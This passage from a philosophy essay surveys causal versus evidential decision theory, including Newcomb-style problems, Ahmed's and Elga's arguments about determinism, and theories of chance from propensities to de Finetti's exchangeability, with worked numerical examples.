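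She might appeal to something other than rational choice, such as a rule that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why the man should respect that rule when ignoring it reliably saves him money. Or she might say that one thing causes another only if it would be rational to use the first to get the second. But then she can't use CDT to work out whether he should pay, because she won't know what causes what until she knows whether paying is rational. She needs another account of rational choice, which Price and Liu presume will have to be the evidential one.

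That last step needs more support, because a causalist could rely on her judgements about particular cases, as people on both sides of the Newcomb debate often do. But the demand for an explanation is harder to avoid, and causalists can respond to it in several ways.

### Is this only a new name for EDT?

James Joyce defines a Newcomb problem as one in which the agent believes that her choice doesn't affect the prediction. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book containing Price and Liu's chapter, Gallow notes that their case is not a Newcomb problem by this definition. One could go further and say that Price and Liu have only relabeled the correlations that EDT already uses as "causation".

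Price accepts that the choice of words is a matter of terminology. His claim about what to do doesn't depend on it, because he also recommends one box to people who keep the ordinary meaning of "cause". Still, the objection shows that he hasn't reconciled the two sides as fully as he suggests. When the predictor is a seer, two-boxers who accept his proposal have to change what they do, whereas one-boxers only have to change how they talk.

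### Does physics settle what causes what?

Price claims that we can't explain what causation is without mentioning its role in choice. A causalist might object that physics determines what causes what, whether or not the answer is useful to anyone. Nothing physical travels from the man's "Click!" to yesterday's post, and there were causes long before there were agents. Price agrees that causes existed before agents, just as chances existed before any creature had credences. But the causalist still has to explain why this physical relation should matter to someone deciding what to do.

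Gallow offers a real reason to care about influence that doesn't assume CDT is true. In Gallow's example, two boxes always contain the same amount. A perfect predictor put $100 in each if it predicted that the agent would take the left box, and $10 in each if it predicted that she would take the right. Under EDT, taking the left box is worth $90 more than taking the right, so she should be willing to pay up to $90 to take it. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think she was wasting the money. According to Gallow, she confuses her control over what it is rational for her to believe about the contents with control over the contents themselves.

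An EviCausalist can reply that the friend is in the wrong position to judge. He already knows how much is in the boxes, so her choice gives him no evidence about their contents. If he told her, she could take the other box and prove the predictor wrong. For the agent, who doesn't know, taking the left box ensures that it contains $100. Deciding who is right requires knowing what the boxes would have contained if she had chosen differently.

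### Do counterfactuals settle it?

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on a book by Arif Ahmed, points out that a causalist can begin with the idea that whether a choice is right depends on what would happen if one made it. She doesn't have to begin with a theory of causation. She can say that if the man had kept quiet, the envelope still wouldn't have contained a bill, and he would have saved tuppence.

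Price and Liu answer that counterfactuals are as open to dispute as causes. They quote an exchange from Dummett in which each of two boxes holds either £10 or £1,000, depending on a psychologist's prediction. Smith opens both, gets £20, and says he would have got no more than £10 by opening one. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett concedes that Smith's statement probably fits ordinary usage better, but denies that this makes Smith's choice rational. Price and Liu think he concedes too much, and that Jones can insist on his own counterfactual.

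Everyday examples, such as a declined bet on a coin that then lands heads, don't help much in choosing between the two accounts. Declining was no evidence about the coin, so an EviCausalist agrees that the bet would have won. The accounts differ only in cases like Newcomb's problem, where people already disagree about what to do.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think that neither side can break this deadlock. A causalist can keep asking why the one-boxer passed up $1,000, even if the one-boxer rejects the counterfactual behind the question. In their view, each choice can look absurd by the other side's standards without being irrational. Their argument is a good defence of the claim that two-boxing is coherent, even for agents with foreknowledge, but they don't claim to have shown that it is correct.

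Price thinks a deadlock is enough to count against causalists, because they then can't explain why causation, as they understand it, should guide choice. Lewis had demanded a similar explanation from rival theories of chance. But Price's side needs an explanation too. Lewis could say that credences guide choice because they are largely dispositions to act. Price and Liu want to say the same about credences in outcomes given acts, so they define these by the agent's behaviour, in a way meant to be neutral between CDT and EDT. A neutral definition can explain why causal beliefs are connected with choice. But because it fits someone who takes both boxes as well as someone who takes one, it gives a two-boxer no reason to change her mind.

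## What chances could be, and deterministic worlds

In the button example, hypothesis K1 includes the claim that if the agent pressed, her chance of winning would be 0.8. Price asked what makes claims about causes true, and the same question applies to this claim. CDT needs an account of chance that covers unperformed acts too, because an agent always compares the act she performs with acts she doesn't. The account also needs to explain why she should be guided by chances.

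### Propensities

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that probabilities are propensities, which are dispositions of a physical set-up to produce certain results, much as fragility is the disposition of a glass to break. D. H. Mellor developed the idea in the 1970s. In his version, a coin has a lasting disposition to give heads a certain chance when it is tossed.

Unperformed acts are no problem for the propensity view. A coin keeps its disposition even if nobody tosses it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Propensities also run in the direction CDT needs, from act to result. Paul Humphreys pointed out that this makes them an odd fit for probability theory, which also lets us calculate the probability of an earlier event given a later one. Forgetting to water a plant may give it a propensity to die, but a dead plant has no propensity to have gone unwatered. This is a problem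 for the view that all probabilities are propensities, but not for Lewis's formula, which only needs the chances of outcomes given acts.

The account does much less to explain why chance should guide anyone. It isn't clear why a tendency of strength 0.8 should call for a credence of 0.8 rather than 0.7. Lewis complained in 1994 that philosophers aren't entitled to call something "chance" until they have shown that knowing about it could constrain a reasonable person's credences. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, suspect that propensities add a mysterious force to physics, and point out that, quantum mechanics aside, physical systems often look deterministic on close inspection. If a coin's exact state before the toss settles how it lands, then a coin in that state seems to have no propensities except 0 and 1, a consequence Popper accepted.

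### Patterns in what happens

On Lewis's 1994 version of the Humean view, the chances are the probabilities assigned by the best systematisation of the world's history. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit, where fit measures how probable the system makes the actual history.

Suppose a world contains a million tosses of similar coins, and 500,100 land heads. A system that gives every toss a 0.5001 chance of heads fits this history only slightly better than one that gives every toss 0.5, making it about 2% more probable. The 0.5 system is simpler, so the chance of heads is plausibly 0.5 even though the frequency is 0.5001.

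A best system can also supply chances for acts nobody performs. If it contains the rule that any toss of a certain kind of coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, that rule also covers a coin of that kind that stays in someone's pocket. But the rules are in the system because of events that did happen. The system gives a chance of success to an act unlike any ever performed only if one of its rules covers that act.

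Lewis thought that a deterministic world has only trivial chances, but other Humeans disagree. Barry Loewer adds a probability distribution over the initial conditions of the universe to the deterministic laws. The distribution counts as a law because it provides a great deal of information about things like gases and coins while making the laws only slightly more complex. Hoefer doesn't require chances to come from the fundamental laws. On his view, stable patterns in the results of roulette wheels are enough for those results to have chances.

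Humeans can explain more easily than Popper why chance should guide choice. If the chances are close to the actual frequencies, betting in line with them will do reasonably well over all the bets of that kind that people ever make. But this holds only for the whole collection of bets, and an agent deciding on one bet may never make another. The explanation also raises the problem of undermining futures, because it makes the chances depend on events that haven't happened yet.

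### A spinning wheel

On an older view, chances in a deterministic world just reflect our ignorance. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* reports that philosophers between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries thought probabilities had to do with managing opinion and had no fundamental role in science. A coin-tossing machine built by Persi Diaconis and his colleagues makes this view tempting. It is so precise that a coin placed in it heads up always lands heads up. An ordinary toss might start the coin off in exactly the same way, and the only important difference seems to be that we don't know how it will land.

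Ignorance alone can't explain chance, however. Gallow remarks in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* that a casino could hardly defend an unfair die by saying nobody knew it was loaded. Whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed, not on what anyone knows. An adequate account has to explain why chance seems to depend on physical facts as well as on ignorance.

The method of arbitrary functions, which goes back to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré, helps with this. For example, suppose a roulette wheel has 36 pockets of 10° each, alternately black and red, and a fixed pointer starts at the beginning of a black pocket. Someone spins the wheel at an initial speed of V degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ. The wheel stops after V/δ seconds, having turned V²/2δ degrees. It stops on black if that total is between 0° and 10°, on red if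 it is between 10° and 20°, and so on, alternating every 10°.

Let δ be 50 degrees per second per second, so that the wheel turns V²/100 degrees. At an initial speed of 500 it turns 2,500° and stops at the very start of a black pocket. At 501 it turns just over 2,510° and stops on red. At around 1,000, an extra half a degree per second changes the colour. Anyone whose credence is spread fairly smoothly over many possible speeds must therefore give red and black almost equal credence.

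| Credence about the initial speed | Resulting credence in red |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 500 to 600 | 0.4996 |
| Spread evenly from 900 to 1,000 | 0.4999 |
| Spread from 500 to 1,000, rising steadily from zero | 0.5005 |
| Spread evenly from 500 to 500.9 | 0 |

The people in the top two rows completely disagree about the speed, but they are almost equally confident of red. The person in the bottom row is the exception, because she thinks she knows the speed to within one degree per second.

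Mathematicians have dealt with exceptions like her by taking limits. For instance, as the speeds increase, the probability of red approaches 1/2 for any continuous spread of credence. Gallow objects that these limits reveal little about real wheels, which turn slowly. A wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would set off a thermonuclear reaction and give no readable result.

### Chance as reasonable credence

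The statistician Leonard Savage drew the subjectivist conclusion from the wheel that the chance of red is a matter of agreement between people with different but diffuse opinions about the speed. Gallow makes three objections. Some people have narrow opinions like the one in the bottom row, and may even have good evidence for them. Someone who doesn't know that a die is loaded may give each side a credence of 1/6, although the chances are unequal. And most people who bet on roulette have no opinion about the wheel's initial speed.

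Wayne Myrvold's epistemic chances avoid most of these problems. They are the credences it would be reasonable to have about the initial conditions, and so about the result, if one knew the relevant physics, whether or not anyone actually has them. Myrvold assumes that we can't generally get good evidence about a wheel's exact speed, so narrow credences like the last one would be unreasonable. Gallow replies that the evidence might be indirect. If an agent has good but misleading evidence that the wheel will stop on black, it may be reasonable for her to concentrate her credence on speeds that lead to black, even though the chance of black is still about 1/2.

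To avoid this, Gallow uses credences it would be reasonable to have before getting any evidence:

Ch(O) = *f*(the initial conditions that lead to O | the dynamics are correct)

Here *f* is a reasonable initial credence function, and the dynamics are the equation that maps initial conditions to outcomes. A claim about chance therefore combines a physical claim about how the wheel works with a claim about which credences are reasonable. Loading a die changes the dynamics, and therefore the chances, whether or not anyone notices.

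On this view, it is easy to explain why chance should guide belief. If the chance of red is 1/2, then 1/2 is a reasonable credence for someone who knows the dynamics and has no further relevant evidence. Gallow turns this into a proof of a version of the principal principle. The proof needs the premise that your credence in O should be *x*, given some evidence and the supposition that *x* is a reasonable initial credence in O given that evidence. Some philosophers reject premises like this, but it demands much less than matching your credences to a physical tendency. A more serious problem is the assumption that some initial credences are unreasonable. A subjectivist like Savage, who allows any coherent initial credences, cannot base chances on facts about which ones are reasonable.

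The account also handles acts that nobody performs, because we can use the wheel's equation to work out where it would stop if spun at any given speed. But the equation is a causal claim. To compare two acts, the agent needs to know which initial conditions each act would change and which it would leave unchanged. So the account relies on causal information to explain conditional chances, and can't also explain where that information comes from.

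One event can also have several chances. In Gallow's example, a slot machine uses a starting number, or seed, to determine whether each pull pays out. A smooth spread of credence over possible seeds gives the 300th pull a chance of about 1/1,000 of paying out. But suppose the casino rolled a die to choose the seed from six candidates, exactly one of which leads to a payout on that pull. Considered from the die roll onwards, the chance is about 1/6. Gallow accepts that both numbers are chances. Someone who knows all this should use 1/6, because what she knows about the six candidates is inadmissible evidence relative to the 1/1,000 chance. Lewis's formula requires a single number for each act and hypothesis, so on this account anyone applying it has to choose which chance to use.

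### Lewis's formula with no intermediate chances

Popper and Lewis held that deterministic worlds have no chances strictly between 0 and 1. As PhilPapers' *Chance and determinism* presents the argument, past states and deterministic laws entail everything that happens later, so things can go only one way. Nina Emery finds this thought very intuitive but observes that more and more philosophers reject it. Lyon (2011) takes a position in between in *Deterministic probability*. He argues that the probabilities in classical statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are objective but aren't chances, and calls them counterfactual probabilities.

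Lewis's formula works whichever side of this argument is right, just as it did for the ticket buyer who thought the chance must be 0 or 1. In a deterministic version of the button example, each dependency hypothesis specifies whether the agent would win if she pressed and whether she would win if she didn't. There are four combinations, and her credences might be as follows.

| Would she win by pressing? | Would she win without pressing? | Credence | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
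|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 90 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 90 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | −10 | 100 |
| No | No | 0.4 | −10 | 0 |

If we weight the outcomes only by her credences in the four hypotheses, pressing is worth 40 and not pressing 30, as in the original example. The principal principle still applies, but it requires only that she be certain of an outcome given that its chance is 1.

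Her credences can be well grounded without intermediate chances. If the machine works like a roulette wheel inside, and she knows how it works but not its exact starting state, almost any reasonable opinion about that state will lead her to similar credences about winning. The calculation is the same whether or not we call the resulting figure a chance.

The table relies on the assumption that the agent could either press or not press, whichever hypothesis is true. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws already settle whether she will press. This matters a great deal if the hypotheses concern the past and the laws themselves, though not if they concern the inside of a slot machine.

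### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed uses bets on such hypotheses to argue against CDT. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes one in which the agent is certain of determinism and must choose whether to raise her arm. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, entails that she won't raise it.

| | P is true | P is false |
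|---|---|---|
| Raise | +$10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise | +$1 | −$10 |

She can't influence yesterday or the laws, so she can't influence P. If her credence in P is 0.5, raising her arm is worth $4.50 on the causal calculation and not raising it is worth −$4.50. Whatever her credence in P, raising is worth $9 more. But if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and if she doesn't, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and that this refutes CDT.

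The payoffs are the same as in Hedden's earlier objection, but that bet was on the laws of nature, whatever they might be, so it mattered whether those laws would have failed if the agent had chosen differently. P is about the *actual* laws, so a hypothetical failure of the laws wouldn't make it false.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* argues that the word "actual" causes a separate problem. Suppose someone offers you a bet that everything is just as it actually is. It pays $1 if you are right and costs $10 if you are wrong. You can't lose. But if you had bet *against* this proposition, your bet would have been different from what it actually is, so the proposition would have been false and you would have won $10. CDT then seems to advise against betting on a logical truth. The mistake is to read "actually" one way when judging that the bet is safe and another way when considering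 what would have happened. The blog post suggests that Ahmed's past bet may get some of its force from the same shift.

The post also discusses how anyone would settle the bet. If the bookmaker just checks whether you raised your arm, the payoff depends on your act, not on the distant past, and CDT agrees that you should leave your arm down. To get a clean case, we would have to name a particular theory of physics and describe the state of the world long ago without using the word "actual". The post describes that case as so similar to Newcomb's problem that raising the arm seems right.

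Ahmed's bet on the laws is harder to dismiss. The agent has credence 0.9 that some deterministic theory D states the true laws. She must affirm or deny D, and she cares only about saying something true, which is worth 1. Obviously she should affirm it. But suppose the past would have been the same whatever she did. If D is true and she is going to affirm it, then the past together with D entails that she affirms it. So if she had denied D, it would have been false, and her denial would have been correct.

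| What is the case | Credence | Would affirming D be correct? | Would denying D be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will affirm it | 0.45 | Yes | Yes, since D would be false |
| D is true and she will deny it | 0.45 | No, since D would be false | No |
| D is false, whatever she does | 0.1 | No | Yes |

Affirming D is worth 0.45 and denying it is worth 0.55, so she should deny D even though she is 90% sure it is true. The difference of 0.1 equals her credence that D is false, and it stays the same however likely she thinks she is to affirm D.

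### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) shows that no formula of the usual kind will work for a causal decision theorist. He combines the bet on the laws, in which the agent affirms D by raising her hand, with a second problem for an agent who has the same credences. Let H be the proposition that the world at the start of 1900 was in a state that, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. In the second problem, the truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and not raising her hand is worth a small amount T.

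| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Don't raise hand | M + T | T |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with what happened in 1900 in place of the prediction. She can't influence what happened in 1900, and keeping her hand down is better by T whether H is true or false. So someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should keep her hand down here.

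Elga's proof covers every theory that ranks an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include EDT and the versions of CDT proposed by Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. *R*(X) is the probability of X on the supposition that the agent raises her hand, and *N*(X) is its probability on the supposition that she doesn't.

- For raising her hand to be better in the bet on the laws, *R*(D) must be greater than *N*(not D).
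- For keeping her hand down to be better in the second problem, however large M is and however small T is, *R*(H) must be no greater than *N*(H). If raising her hand made H even slightly more probable, a large enough M would make it worthwhile.

If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true as well, so *R*(D) can't be greater than *R*(H). If H is true and she doesn't raise her hand, D must be false, so *N*(H) can't be greater than *N*(not D). Putting these together gives

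*R*(D) ≤ *R*(H) ≤ *N*(H) ≤ *N*(not D),

which contradicts the requirement for the bet on the laws.

Causal decision theorists normally hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence, so the probabilities of D and H shouldn't depend on which act she supposes. This is impossible if her credence in D is 0.9. If she keeps D at 0.9, H must have a probability of at least 0.9 when she supposes that she raises her hand, and at most 0.1 when she supposes that she doesn't. *Decision-making under determinism* traces Ahmed's arguments to this problem. The agent has no control over the past or the laws, but together they entail what she chooses, so she can't hold both fixed while varying her choice.

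So the difficulty comes from what the theory holds fixed, not from a lack of chances. Chance doesn't appear in Elga's proof, which applies to versions of CDT that use chances and to versions that don't. Adding deterministic chances wouldn't help. Even if Gallow's account gave the agent a 50% chance of raising her hand, it would still be impossible for her to raise it if D were true and H false. The difficulty goes away if she is certain that the laws are indeterministic and leave both acts open, because both acts are then compatible with the past and the laws, whatever the exact chance of each.

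### What to give up

Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the past would have been slightly different and the laws would have been the same. On this view, you should affirm D and leave your arm down in Ahmed's past bet. One objection, from the blog post on Ahmed's book, is that this makes keeping your arm down look good because of a desirable past state that the act doesn't bring about. Kment adds that a new bet can exploit the view. The payoffs are as before, but the proposition is now that the laws, whatever they are, together with yesterday's *actual* state entail that you won't raise your arm. If the laws are fixed, so is the truth of this proposition, and the theory again recommends a sure loss. However, this bet relies on the word "actual", so the earlier doubts apply to it too.

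Alternatively, the laws could vary. This is more natural for Humeans, who think that laws summarise what happens. Elga notes that Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that, on this view, a present choice can influence what the laws are. But it would be strange to deny a well-supported theory of physics on the grounds that denying it might make it false.

A more radical response is to consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same but the agent does something else. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* mentions this proposal, and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* develops it. Allowing such worlds would block Elga's proof, which relies on giving these combinations a probability of zero. Joyce argues instead that if D is true, one of the agent's apparent options isn't available to her, so she isn't facing a real decision and can ignore the possibility that D is true.

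### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) tries to keep both verdicts that Elga shows to be in conflict. On this account, the agent's credences change as she deliberates: as she becomes more confident that she will do something, she also becomes more confident that the laws predicted it. She can begin both of Elga's problems with the same credences and have different ones by the time she acts.

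Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. An accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the agent would go. The agent's credence that the predictor expected her to stay is 0.75, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As the agent settles on staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, another predictor has paid $20 into the agent's bank account if he predicted she would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever he predicted. Going is now worth $5 more than staying, whatever her credence about the prediction. As she settles on going, she becomes surer that she hasn't got the $20.

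If she faces both problems at once, their payoffs are added together and going no longer dominates staying. Going is better only if her credence that she will go is above 0.2. Fusco points out that the combined problem isn't a Newcomb problem, so CDT has no special commitment to either act in it.

This works for New Jersey, but it probably doesn't carry over to Elga's cases. In New Jersey, a credence of 0.75 supports both choices before any deliberation, since staying is better by $3.75 in one problem and going is better by $5 in the other. In Elga's cases, *no* set of credences supports both choices, including the credences the agent ends up with. If she holds H fixed throughout, as two-boxing in his second problem requires, affirming D can never be better than denying it, however much her credences change. In the bet on the laws above, an agent who has become certain that she will affirm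 D values affirming it at 0.9 and denying it at 1. Fusco argues that she can avoid saying whether the past or the laws would have been different, but without an answer, it is hard to see how the agent can work out what denying D is worth.

### Kment's hybrid

Kment changes the formula instead. He thinks the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If it is possible in this sense for her to raise her arm, then P is false and she loses $1. If it is possible for her not to raise it, P is true and she wins $1. So she should leave her arm down.

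In the bet on the laws, the rule usually, but not always, recommends affirming D. Kment describes an agent who is in a room with three blackboards and knows that exactly one of them has a true message on it.

| Message | Credence | Acts compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| D is true, and D and the past entail that she denies it | 0.6 | Deny |
| D is true, and D and the past entail that she affirms it | 0.1 | Affirm |
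| D is false, and the laws leave her choice open | 0.3 | Affirm or deny |

Her credence in D is 0.7. But assuming she can affirm D, only the last two messages remain, and D's probability is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Assuming she can deny D, the first and last remain, and the probability that D is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So she should deny D. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, although others may take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

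Kment shows that his theory amounts to a mixture of EDT and CDT. An agent should follow EDT if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, CDT if she is certain that they don't, and a weighted average of the two if she is unsure. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 that such facts determine her choice, and that if they do, they are equally likely to make her take one box or both. If we assume that she can take one box, the probability that her choice is determined falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and the same is true if we assume that she can take both. Suppose also that the predictor is 99% reliable if her choice is determined, and that if her choice isn't determined, her credence that the million is there is 0.5.

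One box: 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 ≈ $663,000

Two boxes: 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 ≈ $338,000

She should therefore take one box. Kment accepts results like this, and he rejects the principle that an agent should always choose an act that is better however the facts beyond her influence turn out. Two-boxing is hard to justify on this view, because the evidential part of the average favors one box by $979,000, while the causal part favors two boxes by only $1,000. With these figures, an agent should take both boxes only if she is at least 99.8% sure that nothing beyond her influence determines her choice.

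## Rebuilding chance from degrees of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that there are no objective chances. His slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", comes from a 1974 preface that the blog Bayesian Spectacles reprints in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*. He complained there that attempts to give probability a nobler or more scientific status had only caused confusion.

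De Finetti accepted that coins land heads with fairly stable frequencies and that people can learn from them. He claimed that people can do all of this learning with credences about the tosses themselves, and need no credences about the coin's chance of landing heads. His argument relies on a theorem about exchangeable credences, which he presented in *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti credits exchangeability with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief.

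### Exchangeable credences

Suppose an agent will watch three presses of the button. Her credences are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to them. For example, she would give the same credence to win-win-lose, win-lose-win and lose-win-win.

This doesn't mean that she regards the presses as independent. Suppose she has a credence of 1/4 in each possible number of wins, from none to three. Three wins can happen in only one way, so that sequence has a credence of 1/4. Two wins can happen in three ways, so each of those sequences has a credence of 1/12. If the first two presses win, her credence that the next one will win is

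(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Before any presses it was 1/2, so she has learned from what she saw. With exchangeable credences, she learns from the number of wins and ignores their order.

### The theorem

De Finetti's theorem is about series that could continue for ever, with credences that are exchangeable however many presses we consider. For any such credences, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every sequence of *n* results with *k* wins,

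Cr(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the sequence if each press independently has a chance θ of winning. The integral averages this over all values of θ, weighted by μ. The agent's credences about the presses are therefore exactly those of someone who is certain that the chance of winning is the same on every press, doesn't know what it is, and obeys the principal principle. In the three-press example, if μ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives win-win-lose a credence of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before.

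The agent need not have any beliefs about chance. As Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020) explain in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, μ can represent her credences about the long-run proportion of wins. That proportion is a fact about what happens, so de Finetti could accept it.

The proof starts with a long but finite series of *N* presses. Suppose the agent knew that exactly *K* of them would win. Because her credences are exchangeable, she would consider every arrangement of those wins equally likely. Her credences about the first *n* presses would then be the same as if someone were drawing *n* balls, without putting any back, from an urn with *N* balls of which *K* say "win". She doesn't actually know *K*, so she averages over its possible values:

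Cr(sequence) = Σ Cr(*K* wins in *N*) × (probability of drawing the sequence from that urn), summing over all *K*

If *N* is much larger than *n*, drawing *n* balls hardly changes the proportion of wins among those left. The probability of a win on each draw is then close to *K*/*N*, whatever came before, and the probability of the sequence is close to (*K*/*N*)ᵏ(1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. As *N* increases, the agent's credences about *K*/*N* approach a fixed distribution, μ, and the sum becomes the integral in the theorem. The full proof also has to show that this limit exists.

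### Short series

The theorem can fail for a finite series. Suppose there will be only two presses and the agent is certain that exactly one will win. She gives win-lose and lose-win a credence of 1/2 each, so her credences are exchangeable. But these credences can't come from uncertainty about a fixed chance of winning. To rule out two wins, she would have to be sure that the chance was 0, and to rule out two losses, she would have to be sure that it was 1.

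The agent in the four-toss world had credences of this kind, since seeing one head made her *less* confident of another, which never happens when an agent is uncertain about a fixed chance.

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed how quickly the difference shrinks. If an agent's credences are exchangeable over *n* presses, her credences about the first *k* are within 2*ck*/*n* of a mixture of fixed chances, where *c* is the number of possible results per press. A press either wins or loses, so *c* is 2 and the bound is 4*k*/*n*. For the first 10 of 1,000 presses, the bound is 0.04, so her credence in any event in those 10 presses is within 4 percentage points of the probability the mixture gives it. For the first 10 of a million, the bound is 0.00004.

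The urn version holds exactly for a series of any length. A subjectivist who dislikes infinite series can therefore say that the agent is uncertain how many of a finite number of presses will win, and treat the integral as a convenient approximation.

### A decision without chances

Suppose the agent has a record of 20 rounds. Someone pressed the button in 10 of them, and 8 of those rounds won the prize. Nobody pressed it in the other 10, and 3 of those won. Pressing still costs $10, and the prize is $100. For now, assume that she considers the next round exchangeable with the recorded rounds of the same kind, and that she learns nothing about rounds of one kind from rounds of the other.

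To predict the next result, she needs only joint credences about the observations themselves, as Bernardo points out. Let her give equal credence in advance to every possible number of wins, which is the finite counterpart of spreading μ evenly. Ten presses can include anything from 0 to 10 wins, so each number has a credence of 1/11. There are 45 ways to arrange 8 wins among 10 presses, so her credence in the exact sequence on record was 1/11 × 1/45 = 1/495. If the next press also wins, there will be 9 wins in 11 presses, which can happen in 55 ways. Her credence in that longer sequence was 1/12 × 1/55 = 1/660. Given the record, her credence that the next press will win is therefore

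(1/660) / (1/495) = 9/12 = 0.75.

The same calculation for 3 wins in 10 rounds without pressing gives 4/12. In general, *k* wins in *n* rounds give (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

Press: 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65

Don't press: 0.333 × 100 = 33.3

She should press. Someone who believed in chances and thought every pair of chances equally likely would get the same two numbers for her expected chances, so her beliefs about chance would make no difference to what she did.

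### Recovering talk of chance

Subjectivists still have to explain what people mean when they say that the chance of winning is 0.8. Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey both tried to do this using only credences.

In *Causal Necessity* (1980), Skyrms used resilience, which measures how well a credence survives new information. It is 1 minus the largest amount by which the credence would change if the agent learned any combination of facts from some chosen list. On this view, treating a probability as a chance means having a highly resilient credence. The agent who was unsure which model of machine she had gave herself a 0.5 probability of winning by pressing. Learning the model would move this to 0.8 or 0.2, so its resilience with respect to the model is 0.7. If she thought both models gave her a 0.5 chance, her credence would still be 0.5, but its resilience would be 1.

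The list of facts can't include the result itself, or no credence would be resilient. Subjectivists therefore have to say which facts belong on the list, just as Lewis had to say which evidence is admissible. A credence can also be resilient because the agent is stubborn, so resilience doesn't guarantee that a credence is sensible.

Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* presents his method, objectification, as part of a "hard-core subjectivist's guide to objective chance" and refers readers to his book *The Logic of Decision* for the details. The agent begins with a partition, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The objectified probability of winning is her credence in winning given whichever hypothesis is true. With the two models as the partition, it is 0.8 if the machine is a K1 and 0.2 if it is a K2. She can be uncertain which value is correct, just as people are uncertain about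 chances. Her credence in winning, given that the objectified probability is 0.8, is automatically 0.8, so the principal principle follows from the definition and needs no separate defence.

The result depends on the partition. If she divided the possibilities into winning and losing, every objectified probability would be 0 or 1. Skyrms later suggested using the symmetries in the agent's own credences to choose a partition. If her credences about an endless series of presses are exchangeable, she can group the possible series by their long-run proportion of wins, which stays the same when a finite number of results are reordered. Given that the proportion is 0.8, her credence in winning on any press is 0.8, and learning the results of other presses won't change it. This is de Finetti's theorem again, with the long-run proportion in place of an unknown chance.

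### Why people agree

If chances are only opinions, it may seem surprising that people agree about them so often. Suppose a second agent sees the same record but starts out fairly sure that both proportions are near one half. After *k* wins in *n* rounds, her credence in another win is (*k* + 50)/(*n* + 100).

| Record for each option | Open-minded agent: press | Open-minded agent: don't press | Doubtful agent: press | Doubtful agent: don't press |
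|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, with 8 and 3 wins | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.527 | 0.482 |
| 1,000 rounds, with 800 and 300 wins | 0.799 | 0.300 | 0.773 | 0.318 |
| 100,000 rounds, with 80,000 and 30,000 wins | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.300 |

After 10 rounds of each kind, the doubtful agent values pressing at 42.7 and not pressing at 48.2, so she shouldn't press. After 1,000 rounds she should, and after 100,000 the two agents hardly differ.

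David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. If two people initially give zero credence to exactly the same events, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they see the same evidence. Savage, in remarks that a statistics blog reposted in 2016, wrote that the role of subjective probability is in a sense "to make statistics less subjective".

Merging can take far longer than an agent has before she must choose, and it never happens if one person is certain from the start that the proportion is exactly one half. So the common complaint that de Finetti's theory is too permissive, which *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* discusses, still has some force. The theorem allows both the doubtful agent's credences and the open-minded agent's, although they lead to opposite choices after 10 rounds.

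### From the record to the next act

The calculation for the button assumed that the agent's next press was exchangeable with the presses on record, which de Finetti's theorem can't establish. If the record came from the customers who found the K2 model more tempting, their results may be exchangeable with one another and with the result of the next customer who gives in to temptation. The theorem would then give an accurate forecast for those customers, about 38%, but that would be the wrong number for the agent's own decision.

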